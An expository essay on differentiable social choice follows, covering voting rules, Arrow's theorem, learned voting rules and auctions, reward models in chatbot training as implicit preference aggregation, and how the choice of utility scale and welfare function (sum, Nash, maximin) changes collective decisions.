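# Normative Content in Differentiable Social Choice

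## How a collective decision becomes an optimisation problem

Differentiable social choice is a family of methods for reaching group decisions by numerical optimisation. A designer writes a formula with adjustable numbers and picks a score for how well it does. The formula may be a voting rule, a scheme for allocating goods or a model of what people want. A computer adjusts the numbers in small steps until the score stops improving. "Differentiable" means that we can compute how a small change in the numbers changes the score.

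Social choice theory is much older. It studies how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgements into collective ones. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda worked on it in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) named the combined field and reviewed it, from auctions and town budgets to the training of language models on human feedback. Somebody still has to choose the score, the formula and the data, even if a computer does all the adjusting. Those choices affect who gets their way when people disagree.

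### Profiles, rules and axioms

A profile is the list of all participants' preferences over the options. The table shows a small profile with 100 people and three options. Its last three columns show how much each person values each option, but the voting rules below use only the rankings.

| People | Ranking | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A over B over C | 10 | 3 | 1 |
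| 45 | B over C over A | 2 | 10 | 6 |

A social choice rule is a function that turns a profile into a collective decision or ranking. Plurality rule counts first places, so A wins with 55 to B's 45 and C's zero. Condorcet preferred to compare the options two at a time. An option that a majority prefers to each other option taken singly is a Condorcet winner, and A is one here, since it beats B by 55 to 45 and C by the same margin. Borda's method, the Borda count, scores positions. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place nothing:

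- A: 55 × 2 = 110
- B: 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145
- C: 45 × 1 = 45

So B wins by a wide margin, although nobody's ranking has changed. Supporters of A can point out that a majority ranks it first. Supporters of B can reply that 45 people put A last and nobody puts B last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the dispute as still open and lists scholars on both sides. It also works through an election with 21 voters in which plurality, Condorcet and Borda give three different winners.

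One way to choose between rules is to list the properties that a rule ought to have, which social choice theorists call axioms. Anonymity is the axiom that swapping two voters' ballots must not change the result, and neutrality is the corresponding requirement for options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every profile, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and responds to changes of vote in the right direction (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*).

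Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options for a group can meet all five of the following conditions. The rule must work for any profile. Its output must be a proper ranking, with no cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking must agree, which is the Pareto condition. No one person may dictate the result. Finally, the group's ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

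Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. If one person ranks A over B over C, a second B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Borda count never cycles, but it breaks independence. Suppose that 36 of the 55 people in the example move C above B, so that they rank A over C over B. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, yet B falls to 109 points while A keeps its 110, so the group now ranks A first.

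Those 36 people might do this on purpose, without actually preferring C to B. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that the problem is general. If a rule always names a single winner, accepts every profile, can elect at least three different options and is not a dictatorship, then there is at least one profile at which someone gets a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not show how often such profiles occur, and a would-be manipulator needs to know a good deal about everyone else's ballots. The theorem also applies to neural networks. An and Du stress that a learned rule that picks winners deterministically remains open to manipulation in principle, however it was trained.

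Arrow regarded his conditions as "value judgments", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) points out, and accepted that some choice problems do not call for all of them. Calling them axioms can therefore mislead, since nobody has to accept them as they accept the axioms of geometry. Anyone who builds a rule must drop one of the conditions or give the rule more information than rankings. Amartya Sen and others took the second option and showed that suitable rules exist when the inputs include welfare measures that can be compared between people. The numbers in the table serve as such measures.

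### Objectives, losses and gradients

An objective is a quantity that an optimiser maximises or minimises. A loss is an objective that it minimises.

Some voting rules give 2 points for a first place, *s* points for a second and none for a third. With *s* = 1 this is the Borda count, and with *s* = 0 it is plurality. In the example, A has 110 points whatever *s* is, while B has 90 + 55*s*. With 100 voters, B's lead over A is 0.55*s* − 0.20 points per voter.

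Now let the designer believe that the majority's favourite ought to win, and ask for A to finish 0.10 points per person ahead. The following loss measures how far the rule is from that target:

L(*s*) = (0.55*s* − 0.20 + 0.10)² = (0.55*s* − 0.10)²

If we start from the Borda count, where *s* = 1, the loss is 0.45², or 0.2025. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *s* changes, here 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. Because it is positive, raising *s* would increase the loss, so gradient descent lowers *s* by the gradient times a step size. With a step size of 1, *s* becomes 1 − 0.495 = 0.505 and the loss drops to about 0.032, but B still leads. A second step brings *s* to about 0.31, and A wins.

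Training a neural network uses the same procedure, but adjusts millions of numbers instead of *s*. A designer who wanted B to win would have written a different target, and gradient descent would have optimised for it just as well.

The loss above has to use B's lead rather than just the name of the winner. Moving *s* from 1 to 0.99 leaves B the winner, so a loss that used only the winner would have zero gradient there. The winner changes only at *s* = 20/55, or about 0.36, and does so abruptly. Designers therefore replace winners with scores or probabilities, which change smoothly.

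Constraints restrict the values the optimiser can choose. Suppose the designer also wants second places to count for something, and decides that *s* should be at least 0.5. The designer can apply this principle through a hard constraint or a penalty, and here the two produce different winners. A hard constraint excludes lower values, so the descent stops at 0.5 and B wins. A penalty allows lower values but increases their loss. If the designer adds 0.1 × (0.5 − *s*)² to the loss whenever *s* is below 0.5, the total loss is lowest at about *s* = 0.26, and A wins.

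### Systems built to decide, and systems that aggregate anyway

Some of these systems are designed to make a group's decision. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) trained neural networks to act as voting rules. They generate an artificial electorate by drawing each voter's utilities (numbers for how much the voter values each candidate) from a probability distribution, then derive each voter's ranking of the candidates from these utilities. The network receives only the rankings and predicts a winner. A loss function compares this prediction with a target winner, and its gradient is used to update the network. The process then repeats with a new electorate.

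The target can come from an existing voting rule. Networks learned to copy plurality perfectly, and the best of them reproduced the Borda winner 99% of the time. On the Copeland rule, which elects the candidate with the most head-to-head victories, the best reached 83%. The target can also come from what Anil and Bao call an oracle, which uses the hidden utilities to calculate which candidate has the highest social welfare. Anil and Bao leave the definition of social welfare to the designer of the voting system. They trained networks on two definitions, one that adds up utilities and one that also takes account of equality.

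Their loss also penalises all wrong predictions equally, which they listed as a weakness. The network receives the same penalty for electing the second-best of ten candidates as for electing the worst. Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) dropped the target winner in *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*. Their network gives each candidate a probability of winning, and they train it directly on the expected welfare of that lottery, so the penalty for favouring a worse candidate depends on how much welfare is lost.

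Learned auctions belong to the same group. An and Du describe the usual design as a pair of networks, one that decides who gets the goods and one that sets the payments, with the seller's expected revenue as the objective. To encourage honest bids, designers usually add a penalty on regret, which is the most extra a bidder could have gained by misstating what the goods are worth to them. Suppose the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 against a rival bid of 6 wins but gains nothing. Bidding just over 6 would have gained them almost 4, so their regret is almost 4. If the winner paid the second-highest bid instead, bidding 10 would gain them 4 and their regret would be zero. Training reduces the average regret, so some bidders in some auctions may still do better by lying.

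Other systems combine people's preferences although nobody set out to hold a vote. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, begins with people who compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, which is a function that gives each answer a score *r*, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual reward model assumes that

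probability that people prefer *x* to *y* = σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives about 0.73. If the 100 people in the example compared only A and B, the best fit would put A ahead by about 0.2. It would do exactly the same for a crowd of 100 people who all lean very slightly towards A. The two opposed camps have vanished from the model. If the data held all three pairs in equal numbers, B would come out on top, because under those conditions the standard loss ranks options as the Borda count does.

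An and Du generalise from cases like this one to the thesis that loss functions act as "implicit aggregation rules". *Differential Voting* (2026) makes a version of this claim for losses fitted to preference data. According to An and Du, the axioms of the older theory reappear in the network's architecture, in the terms of the loss, and in the criteria that an auditor applies afterwards. A network's architecture can ensure anonymity. One of Anil and Bao's networks encodes each ballot separately, pools the results, such as by adding them, and decodes the total. A sum does not depend on the order of its parts, so no voter can count for more than another. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), Hornischer and Terzopoulou turned anonymity, neutrality, the Pareto condition, independence and the election of Condorcet winners into penalties in the loss and trained networks on them. An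 auditor would draw many profiles and count how often a trained network breaks a given axiom.

In one sense the thesis is true by definition, because anything that turns many people's preferences into one answer is a social choice rule. The stronger claim, that one can tell from the loss which rule it is, holds only under certain conditions. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, warns that the match with the Borda count can fail when annotators see some kinds of answer more often than others, or when the assumed formula does not fit how people choose. An and Du also report a caution from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that an election has a short list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has an enormous space of possible answers and changes while people are still judging it. Given these differences, Arrow's theorem is a warning about the chatbot but does not prove anything about it.

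Arrow's theorem applies in full to networks that do vote on a fixed list of candidates. Hornischer and Terzopoulou say so, and ask instead how close a network can get to satisfying every axiom. But a loss that includes several axioms has to weight them, so somebody must decide how many violations of independence are as bad as one violation of the Pareto condition. Arrow's framework didn't require that decision, because it only considers whether a rule satisfies each axiom or not.

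### What makes a design choice normative

A normative commitment is a judgement about what ought to count, or how much, that a design choice puts into effect whether or not anyone states it. Many design choices involve no such judgement, such as factual assumptions that evidence can overturn. For example, Anil and Bao assumed that voters' utilities follow a certain distribution, and a survey could show that a real electorate is different. Giving the least happy voter's utility more weight than the average is a normative commitment, because no survey could show that it should weigh more.

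Convenience is harder to separate out because it is a motive, and a choice with an innocent motive can still affect people. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) note in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that modellers sometimes pick a loss because it is easy to compute with. A workable test is to swap the choice for a plausible alternative and see whether the decision changes. With half the step size, *s* in the worked example settles more slowly but still at about 0.18, so the step size was only a matter of convenience. Replacing *s* = 1 with *s* = 0 changes the winner, so a designer who used the Borda count because it takes two lines of code has still sided with 45 people against 55.

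A weakness of the test is that its result depends on the profile. If all 100 people ranked B first, every value of *s* from 0 up to 2 would elect B, and the choice of *s* would look harmless. The test is better run on profiles where people disagree, because that is where commitments show up.

Some choices combine mathematical convenience, assumptions about voters and value judgements. Anil and Bao's distribution makes each voter's utilities add up to the same total. This simplifies the mathematics and roughly models voters, but it also gives everyone an equal stake in the election, so a person with a great deal to lose counts no more than one who hardly cares.

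### Where the judgements enter

Laufer and colleagues divide optimisation into four stages. Modelling sets the objective, the options and the constraints. Measurement links the symbols to things in the world. Computing finds a solution, often by solving an easier substitute problem, which they call a relaxation. Application uses the solution. They identify six problems across these stages. Most of their examples come from logistics and management, so the right-hand column of the table applies their scheme to collective decisions.

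| Stage | Problem | How it can arise in a collective decision |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | Misspecified values | The objective adds up satisfaction and omits a right that people care about |
| Modelling | Badly drawn decision boundaries | A rule treats each vote separately, and the same minority loses every time |
| Modelling | Neglect of multiple agents | An auction maximises the seller's revenue, and the bidders' interests enter only through a penalty |
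| Measurement | Mislabelling and mismeasurement | Quick clicks stand in for considered preferences |
| Computing | Faulty relaxation or approximation | A smooth score replaces a count of majorities, and a different option wins |
| Application | "Optimal" as a justification | Officials defend a result as optimal without naming the objective |

In discussing misspecified values, Laufer and colleagues show that two models can contain the same values and still lead to very different outcomes. A city can let private firms run its buses for profit, under a contract that guarantees some service to poor districts, or it can run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Both plans include access and thrift, but access is a constraint in the first and the objective in the second. Solutions tend to sit at the limits set by their constraints, so the firms have reason to provide only the contractual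 minimum, whereas an agency maximising access keeps adding service until it has spent its budget. The opposite mistake is to make a value the objective when it should be a constraint. For example, if a carmaker's sole objective were safety, its best design would be a car that never moved.

Their example of mismeasurement comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers applied a program to some 200 million people a year to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its designers had trained it to predict future costs. Because Black patients had historically had less access to care, their costs understated their needs, and the program recommended fewer of them for extra help. Better optimisation would not have fixed this, because the program already predicted costs well and the error lay in using costs to measure need.

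This is a conceptual argument from cases, so it doesn't show how common each problem is, but its last point doesn't depend on that. Laufer and colleagues observe that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, provided one frames the objective and narrows the options in the right way. The example of the 100 people illustrates this. A is optimal if the aim is to maximise first places, and B if it is to maximise Borda points. C is nobody's first choice and finishes last under both counts, but it is optimal once the designer rules out every option that anyone ranks first.

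## Deciding whose preferences enter, and on what scale

The preferences that go into an objective have to be collected before it can be written. Collecting them means choosing which people to ask, which options to show them, what form the ballot takes and whether to record who gave which answer. If the objective adds up utilities, it also needs a scale on which one person's 10 means the same as another's. In the example of the 100 people, these choices can change the winner even if nobody's opinion changes.

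### Who answers, and about what

No system can ask everyone about everything, so *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models collective decisions based on a sample of preferences. A collector draws pairs of one person and one issue, and records that person's preferences on that issue. A mechanism must then use these records to pick a collective position on every issue, including issues nobody was asked about. Juries, legislatures and the preference data behind a chatbot all fit this description.

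In Qiu's model, the same distribution represents how important each issue is and determines how often it is sampled. For yes-or-no issues, the score of a collective position is the share of person–issue pairs in which the person agrees with it. So if half of a chatbot's comparisons concern cooking, cooking makes up half the score, whether or not anyone thinks it matters that much.

Qiu also works out how large the sample must be. The number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to the flexibility of the possible outcomes, so a chatbot that can adopt almost any combination of positions needs far more pairs than a committee choosing among three fixed packages. Halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many pairs. But this guarantee holds only if the sample is drawn at random from the people whose preferences ought to count. If all the annotators are contractors in one country,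 a bigger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what those contractors want. Sampling also doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem, since Qiu proves similar theorems for mechanisms that work from samples.

### Which options they see

The choice of options matters as much as the choice of people. Direct preference optimisation is a common method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method ranks each option by how often it beats a rival drawn at random from the dataset, so the mix of rivals affects the ranking. In the example, everyone prefers B to C but only 55 people prefer A to C, so comparisons with C help B more than they help A. A comes first if C makes up less than a tenth of the rivals, and B comes first if C makes up more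 than a tenth. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the result holds even with infinite data.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings. When the four possible answers appeared equally often as the alternative in comparisons, the third answer ranked first overall, although every group ranked it only second or third. Shifting a fifth of the sampling changed which answer ranked first.

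Near-duplicates can shift the mix of options without anyone intending it. Suppose a dataset contains A, C and nine slightly reworded versions of B, and all pairs appear equally often. C is now only one option in eleven, so A comes first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a near-copy of an option can substantially shift the standard fitted reward, however close the copy is to the original. They propose weighting each option by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other option in the dataset, then multiplying each comparison in the loss by the weights of both its options. In one of their illustrations, an option has a weight of 0.375, and it and an added near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42, so the copy's weight comes mostly from the original. If A, B and C started with equal weights, the nine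 versions of B would together have roughly the weight B had alone, and B would lead again.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also stood in for three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, romance earned the highest reward until the researchers added near-copies, and then art did. With the weighted loss, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers built this example to show the problem, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is in real datasets. The weighted loss also needs a measure of distance between answers, and whoever judges two answers to be near-copies is deciding that they should share one answer's influence.

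### What the form of the ballot can reveal

When 55 of 100 people choose A over B, a reward model fits the data in exactly the same way whether the people form two opposed camps or are all torn and each pick A with a probability of 55%. The same totals could also come from 10 people who firmly prefer A and 90 who have no preference but toss a coin because the form requires a choice.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no amount of anonymous either-or data can distinguish such cases, because the data determine only the average direction of preference. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise finds that comparisons encode only the probability of preferring one option to another. Yet a designer should probably respond differently to each population. Two firm camps may need separate answers or a compromise,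 whereas hesitation is noise that the designer can average out. If most people don't care, the designer should not have made them choose.

One solution is to ask some people the same question twice. In the divided population, everyone gives the same answer both times, but two different people disagree 49.5% of the time. In the torn population, one person's two answers differ as often as two people's answers do. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement can be measured by subtracting the rate at which people contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other. This gap is less useful for detecting the coin-tossers, who produce a gap of only 4.5 percentage points, so the ballot also needs an option to abstain. In their simulations, a rule based only on anonymous choices picked the right response about as often as chance, while adding both repeated questions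 and abstentions made it possible to identify all three situations. The method assumes that people answer afresh the second time, so those who remember and repeat their first answer will look more decided than they are.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that groups with different preferences can be detected even if each person answers only once and anonymously, provided the ballot offers three options instead of two. Two options are not enough because, if half the population has the exact opposite preferences to the other half, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

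Suppose these people choose between a short, a medium and a long summary, and half prefer longer summaries while half prefer shorter ones. If each step in their preferred direction adds 3 units of reward, about 5% choose the medium summary and the rest split evenly between the short and long ones. People without preferences would choose each summary a third of the time.

Under a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, one choice among three options per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. It requires unlimited numbers of people, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, options that vary enough, and no link between a person's tastes and the options they see. Their experiment with simulated personalities was less impressive. Switching from pairs to triples raised accuracy for two opposed groups from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, while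 models trained with knowledge of each person's group reached 76% and 77%. (Their title calls these "ternary" preferences. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, use the same word for ballots that allow a tie.)

A data collector can also record who gave each answer. Many varied comparisons from one person reveal that person's tastes, but Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. Shirali and colleagues get a partial correction from much less data by pairing each answer with one other from the same person. Strong assumptions can sometimes make it unnecessary to know who answered. In a toy case, the 2023 paper *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* recovered two groups from anonymous data by assuming the correct model of how annotators choose.

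Pooled comparisons do not, in general, provide the average strength of people's preferences. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, even with two people and two options, any algorithm can miss the average reward by an arbitrarily large margin.

### Why adding utilities needs a common unit

Suppose the collector instead asks the 100 people for ratings and gets the values in the table. A's ratings total 640 and B's total 615. The 55 supporters of A each gain 7 points from having A instead of B, or 385 in all, and the other 45 each lose 8, or 360 in all. Comparing these totals makes sense only if a point is worth the same to everyone. But the starting point of each person's scale doesn't matter. If one person adds 100 to all three of their ratings, both totals rise by 100 and A still leads by 25.

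Economists have long disagreed about whether a common unit exists. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody can observe what goes on in another person's mind, so a claim that one person gains more than another loses is a value judgement rather than a finding of economics. But in a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted 1997), he called the practical implications of his dispute with Roy Harrod "very slender". Arrow went further than Robbins, holding that comparisons of utility between people have no meaning, and built his theorem without them.

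Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, notes that rejecting such comparisons was hard to reconcile with economic policy, since many economists who rejected them in theory accepted progressive taxes. Some of them agreed with Robbins that comparisons are value judgements but made them anyway. Others thought comparisons belonged to scientific economics.

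John Harsanyi started from choices between lotteries. One of the 55 people values C at 1, B at 3 and A at 10. On the standard theory of choice under risk, they are indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a two-ninths chance of A and otherwise C. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if society's preferences over lotteries meet the usual rationality conditions and respect unanimous preferences, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that the theorem does not identify the weights. Choosing a person's weight amounts to choosing the unit in which their utility is measured. Choices between lotteries can establish the two-ninths, but they can't show whether the 9 points between this person's best and worst options matter more than the 8 points between someone else's.

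Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to allow comparisons of welfare between people, and asked which kind of comparison each rule needs. A rule that adds up people's welfare needs a common unit, whereas a rule that favours the worst-off person needs comparable levels. Blackorby and Bossert, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Political Economy*, consider this richer information the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, also defends using such comparisons in the theory of voting.

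Robbins was right that no measurement determines how much weight each person's preferences should get. But a designer who refuses to compare people still assigns weights, because any rule that resolves a conflict trades one person's loss against another's gain. Plurality voting does this too, by giving every first-place vote one point no matter how much the voter cares.

### Choosing a scale

Most proposals rescale each person's values by a fixed formula and add them up. Relative utilitarianism sets everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. For the 55, B is then worth 2/9, and for the 45, C is worth 1/2. Another formula divides each person's values by their total, so that they sum to 1. A third divides them by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The last column of the table shows the result of repeating the calculation without C.

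| Scale | Total for A | Total for B | Winner | Winner without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values as given | 640 | 615 | A | A |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 55.0 | 57.2 | B | A |
| Each person's values sum to one | 44.3 | 36.8 | A | B |
| Values divided by standard deviation | 170.1 | 180.5 | B | A |

Everyone prefers B to C, so C should not win, yet removing it reverses the result on all three rescaled versions. According to *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), Arrow noted in 1951 that 0-to-1 scaling is sensitive to adding or deleting options like C.

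Peitler and Schlag accept some dependence on context and derive two forms of relative utilitarianism, each by weakening a different one of Arrow's requirements. One scales utilities over the available options, so A wins once C is gone. The other scales them over every possible option, so C still affects the scale and B wins.

In an example from Pearce, four children can have 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but only if a fifth child dies of a curable illness. If these are the only two outcomes on the scale, one extra toy counts as much as a life, so the four children's preferences outweigh the fifth's. If the scale also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for almost nothing. This gives the humane answer, but somebody has to decide which outcomes count as possible.

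One practical argument for rescaling, which Aziz (2019) notes in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, is that it stops people from outweighing everyone else by reporting enormous numbers. But like Anil and Bao's equal totals, it also treats everyone as having a similar stake, however much they have to lose.

Other scales fix the unit at a reference point. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) mentions giving a chosen pair of options the same values for everyone. If C is worth 0 and B is worth 1 to all 100 people, A wins by about two to one. *Quantifying Inefficiency* describes work by Fleurbaey and Zuber, who instead treat a little extra at a poverty line as equally valuable to everyone. This sets the unit by a moral judgement about poverty, but the judgement is at least explicit.

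### The unit inside a reward model

Reward models have this problem too, even though annotators only make comparisons, because the fitted reward has its own unit. The formula σ(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)) from the previous section is the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by adding random noise to the quality of each option and setting the scale of the noise to 1. If a person's noise has scale *s* instead, the probability of choosing *x* becomes σ((*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))/*s*), where *u* is that person's utility, so the fitted reward is utility divided by *s*. One unit of reward is the gap at which a person picks the better option 73% of the time. The zero point remains arbitrary, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, but it doesn't affect how a sum of rewards ranks the options.

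People who choose consistently therefore appear to care more. Suppose we fit a separate model to each of the 100 people. Each of the 55 picks A over B 73% of the time, and each of the 45 picks B over A 88% of the time. The fitted utility gaps are 1 and 2, so B's supporters appear to gain 90 units in total from B, and A's supporters only 55 from A. But if the utilities are those in the original table, the gaps are 7 and 8, and the percentages differ mainly because the 55 choose more noisily, with *s* at 7 rather than 4. They may just be tired, which *Aggregation* lists among the reasons choices can fail to reflect preferences.

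The same confusion arises between questions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements equal importance. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 comparisons in which five annotators stated how much they would pay to get one answer over another. Stating an amount took the annotators 6–10% longer than simply choosing an answer. Models trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than models trained on choices alone.

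Money is a unit everyone knows, but a rich annotator can offer more of it. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which again gives everyone a similar spread. They treat the result as the preference of a single developer, so they do not claim to have solved the problem of comparing preferences across people.

### Checks for dependence on the scale

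A designer can use a simple calculation to check whether the choice of scale matters, though no calculation can determine which scale is right. For two options, the designer divides the total gain of one side by the total loss of the other. In the example this is 385/360, or about 1.07, so B wins if a point from one of the 45 counts for more than 1.07 points from one of the 55. It counts for 1.13 under 0-to-1 scaling, so B wins, and for 0.78 when values sum to one, so A wins. Anyone who declares A the winner on the original ratings has to defend the assumption that a point from one of the 45 is worth at most about 7% more than a point from one of the 55.

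Other checks change something that should make no difference and run the system again:

- Add a constant to all of one group's ratings. If the 55 add 10 to each of their values, their preferences stay the same, but B now wins by about 41 to 30 when values sum to one.
- Withdraw an option that everyone ranks below another one.
- Insert reworded copies of an option, or change how often it appears in the comparisons.
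- Put the same question twice to a small group, with an option to abstain, and compare how often people contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other.

A designer whose system fails one of these checks can publish the results under each plausible scale and say who chose between them. Often the scales will all give the same result. With 70 supporters of A and 30 of B, for example, B could win only if a point from the minority counted for more than two from the majority, and every scale in the table would elect A, with or without C.

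## Choosing a welfare objective

Even when the ratings are on a common scale, the designer needs a formula, which economists call a social welfare function, to combine them into one score for each option. Adding up the original ratings favors A, by 640 to 615. But A gives 45 people only 2 points each, while B gives everyone at least 3. A designer who cares most about the worst-off people picks B from the same ratings.

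### Three formulas and the family that joins them

The utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility. The Nash function multiplies the utilities together. A product of many numbers soon becomes too large or too small for a computer to handle, so programmers usually add up the logarithms of the utilities instead, which ranks the options in the same order. The maximin function uses only the lowest utility that anyone gets, so the best option is the one where that utility is highest.

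All three belong to a family that Anthony Atkinson brought into the study of inequality in 1970. For a group of people with positive utilities *u*, welfare is

*W* = the sum over all people of *u*^(1−α) / (1−α).

The designer sets α to zero or any positive number. With α = 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. With α = 1, it would divide by zero, so the logarithm of *u* takes its place, and the result is the Nash function. As α grows, the lowest utilities dominate, and in the limit the formula ranks options by the worst-off person, like maximin.

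| α | Weight of a person at 2 relative to a person at 10 | Score of A | Score of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | 640 | 615 | A |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 475.13 | 475.13 | B, by less than 0.001 |
| 1 (Nash) | 5 | 157.8 | 164.0 | B |
| 2 | 25 | −28.0 | −22.8 | B |
| No upper limit (maximin) | All the weight is on the lowest | 2 | 3 | B |

The winner changes just below α = 0.5. C can't win at any α, because everyone gets more utility from B than from C, and every formula in the family gives a higher score when everyone's utility is higher.

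### What a training step does

The weights in the table come from the gradient of *W*. If the utility *u* of one person rises by a tiny amount, *W* rises by that amount times *u*^(−α). With α = 0, this weight is 1 for everyone. With α = 1, it is 1/*u*, so a small gain for someone with utility 2 counts five times as much as the same gain for someone with utility 10.

Each training step changes many people's utilities at once. The optimiser weights each person's change and moves in a direction where the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. These weights depend on α, so the designer makes a judgement about whose gains count more by choosing it.

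To see this in the example, suppose the rule may choose A with probability *p* and B otherwise. Each of the 55 then expects 3 + 7*p* points and each of the 45 expects 10 − 8*p*. At *p* = 0.5 these are 6.5 and 6. Raising *p* by 0.01 gives the 55 a total of 3.85 points and costs the 45 a total of 3.60. With α = 0 the gain is larger, so the optimiser raises *p*. With α = 1 it compares 3.85/6.5, or 0.592, with 3.60/6, or 0.600, and lowers *p*. The three objectives settle in different places:

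| Objective | Probability of A | Expected by each of the 55 | Expected by each of the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Nash | 0.495 | 6.46 | 6.04 |
| Maximin | 7/15, or 0.467 | 6.27 | 6.27 |

The lotteries lower the expected total only slightly here, from 640 to about 627, and the worst-off people expect about 6 points instead of 2. If the options can be shared out, for example by giving A some of the days in a month and B the rest, no lottery is needed.

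These figures come from applying the welfare function to each person's expected utility before the draw. A designer could instead calculate the welfare of A and of B, then average the two, weighted by their probabilities. That average is highest when the better option is certain, so Nash and maximin would then choose B every time. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a fair draw has value because it gives both sides a chance. Harsanyi disagreed because only one side gets its way once the draw is over.

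When α is above zero, a person whose utility is close to 0 gets a very large weight. If the designer has rescaled everyone's worst option to 0, the Nash function rules out any option that even one person ranks last, which leaves only B in the example. Programmers often add a small constant to every utility to keep the numbers finite, and the size of that constant determines how close each person comes to having a veto. Maximin has a different problem, because training usually uses small random batches of people, and the worst-off person in a batch is often better off than the worst-off person in the population.

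### Arguments for each formula

Harsanyi's theorem from the previous section leads to a weighted sum. He also argued for equal weights by supposing that someone must choose between A and B without knowing which of the 100 people they are, with an equal chance of being each. A rational chooser would maximise expected utility and so pick A, which gives 6.40 compared with 6.15 for B. John Rawls replied that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one person. A person can sensibly accept pain today for a greater benefit tomorrow, but choosing A makes some people worse off to benefit others.

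Nash asked in 1950 what two rational bargainers would agree on. He required the outcome to be efficient and to treat the bargainers alike if their positions are alike. He also required it to stay the same if the units of either person's utility change, or if options the bargainers would not have chosen are removed. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions maximises the product of the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement.

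The condition on units solves a problem that adding utilities cannot. If we multiply the ratings of the 45 by ten, the Nash function still picks B, because it compares ratios. Going from A to B multiplies 45 people's utility by 5 and divides 55 people's by 3.3, and 5^45 is greater than 3.3^55. But the zero point now matters. If we add 10 to every rating of the 45, A wins. If C is what happens when nobody agrees, we measure gains from C, so the 45 would lose by accepting A outright, and the Nash lottery gives A a probability of only 0.146. Rawls objected that this kind of settlement rewards people for the strength of their threats.

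Rawls argued that people choosing their society's basic institutions without knowing their place in it, or even the odds of each place, would protect themselves against the worst one because they could not escape it afterwards. Harsanyi answered in 1975 that it is irrational to act as though the worst case were certain. Suppose that 99 people value A at 10 and B at 3, and one person values A at 2 and B at 10. Maximin still picks B because its lowest value is higher. Rawls did not have such cases in mind, and he measured people's positions by their rights, opportunities and income rather than their satisfaction, so a loss function based on the lowest utility is only loosely Rawlsian.

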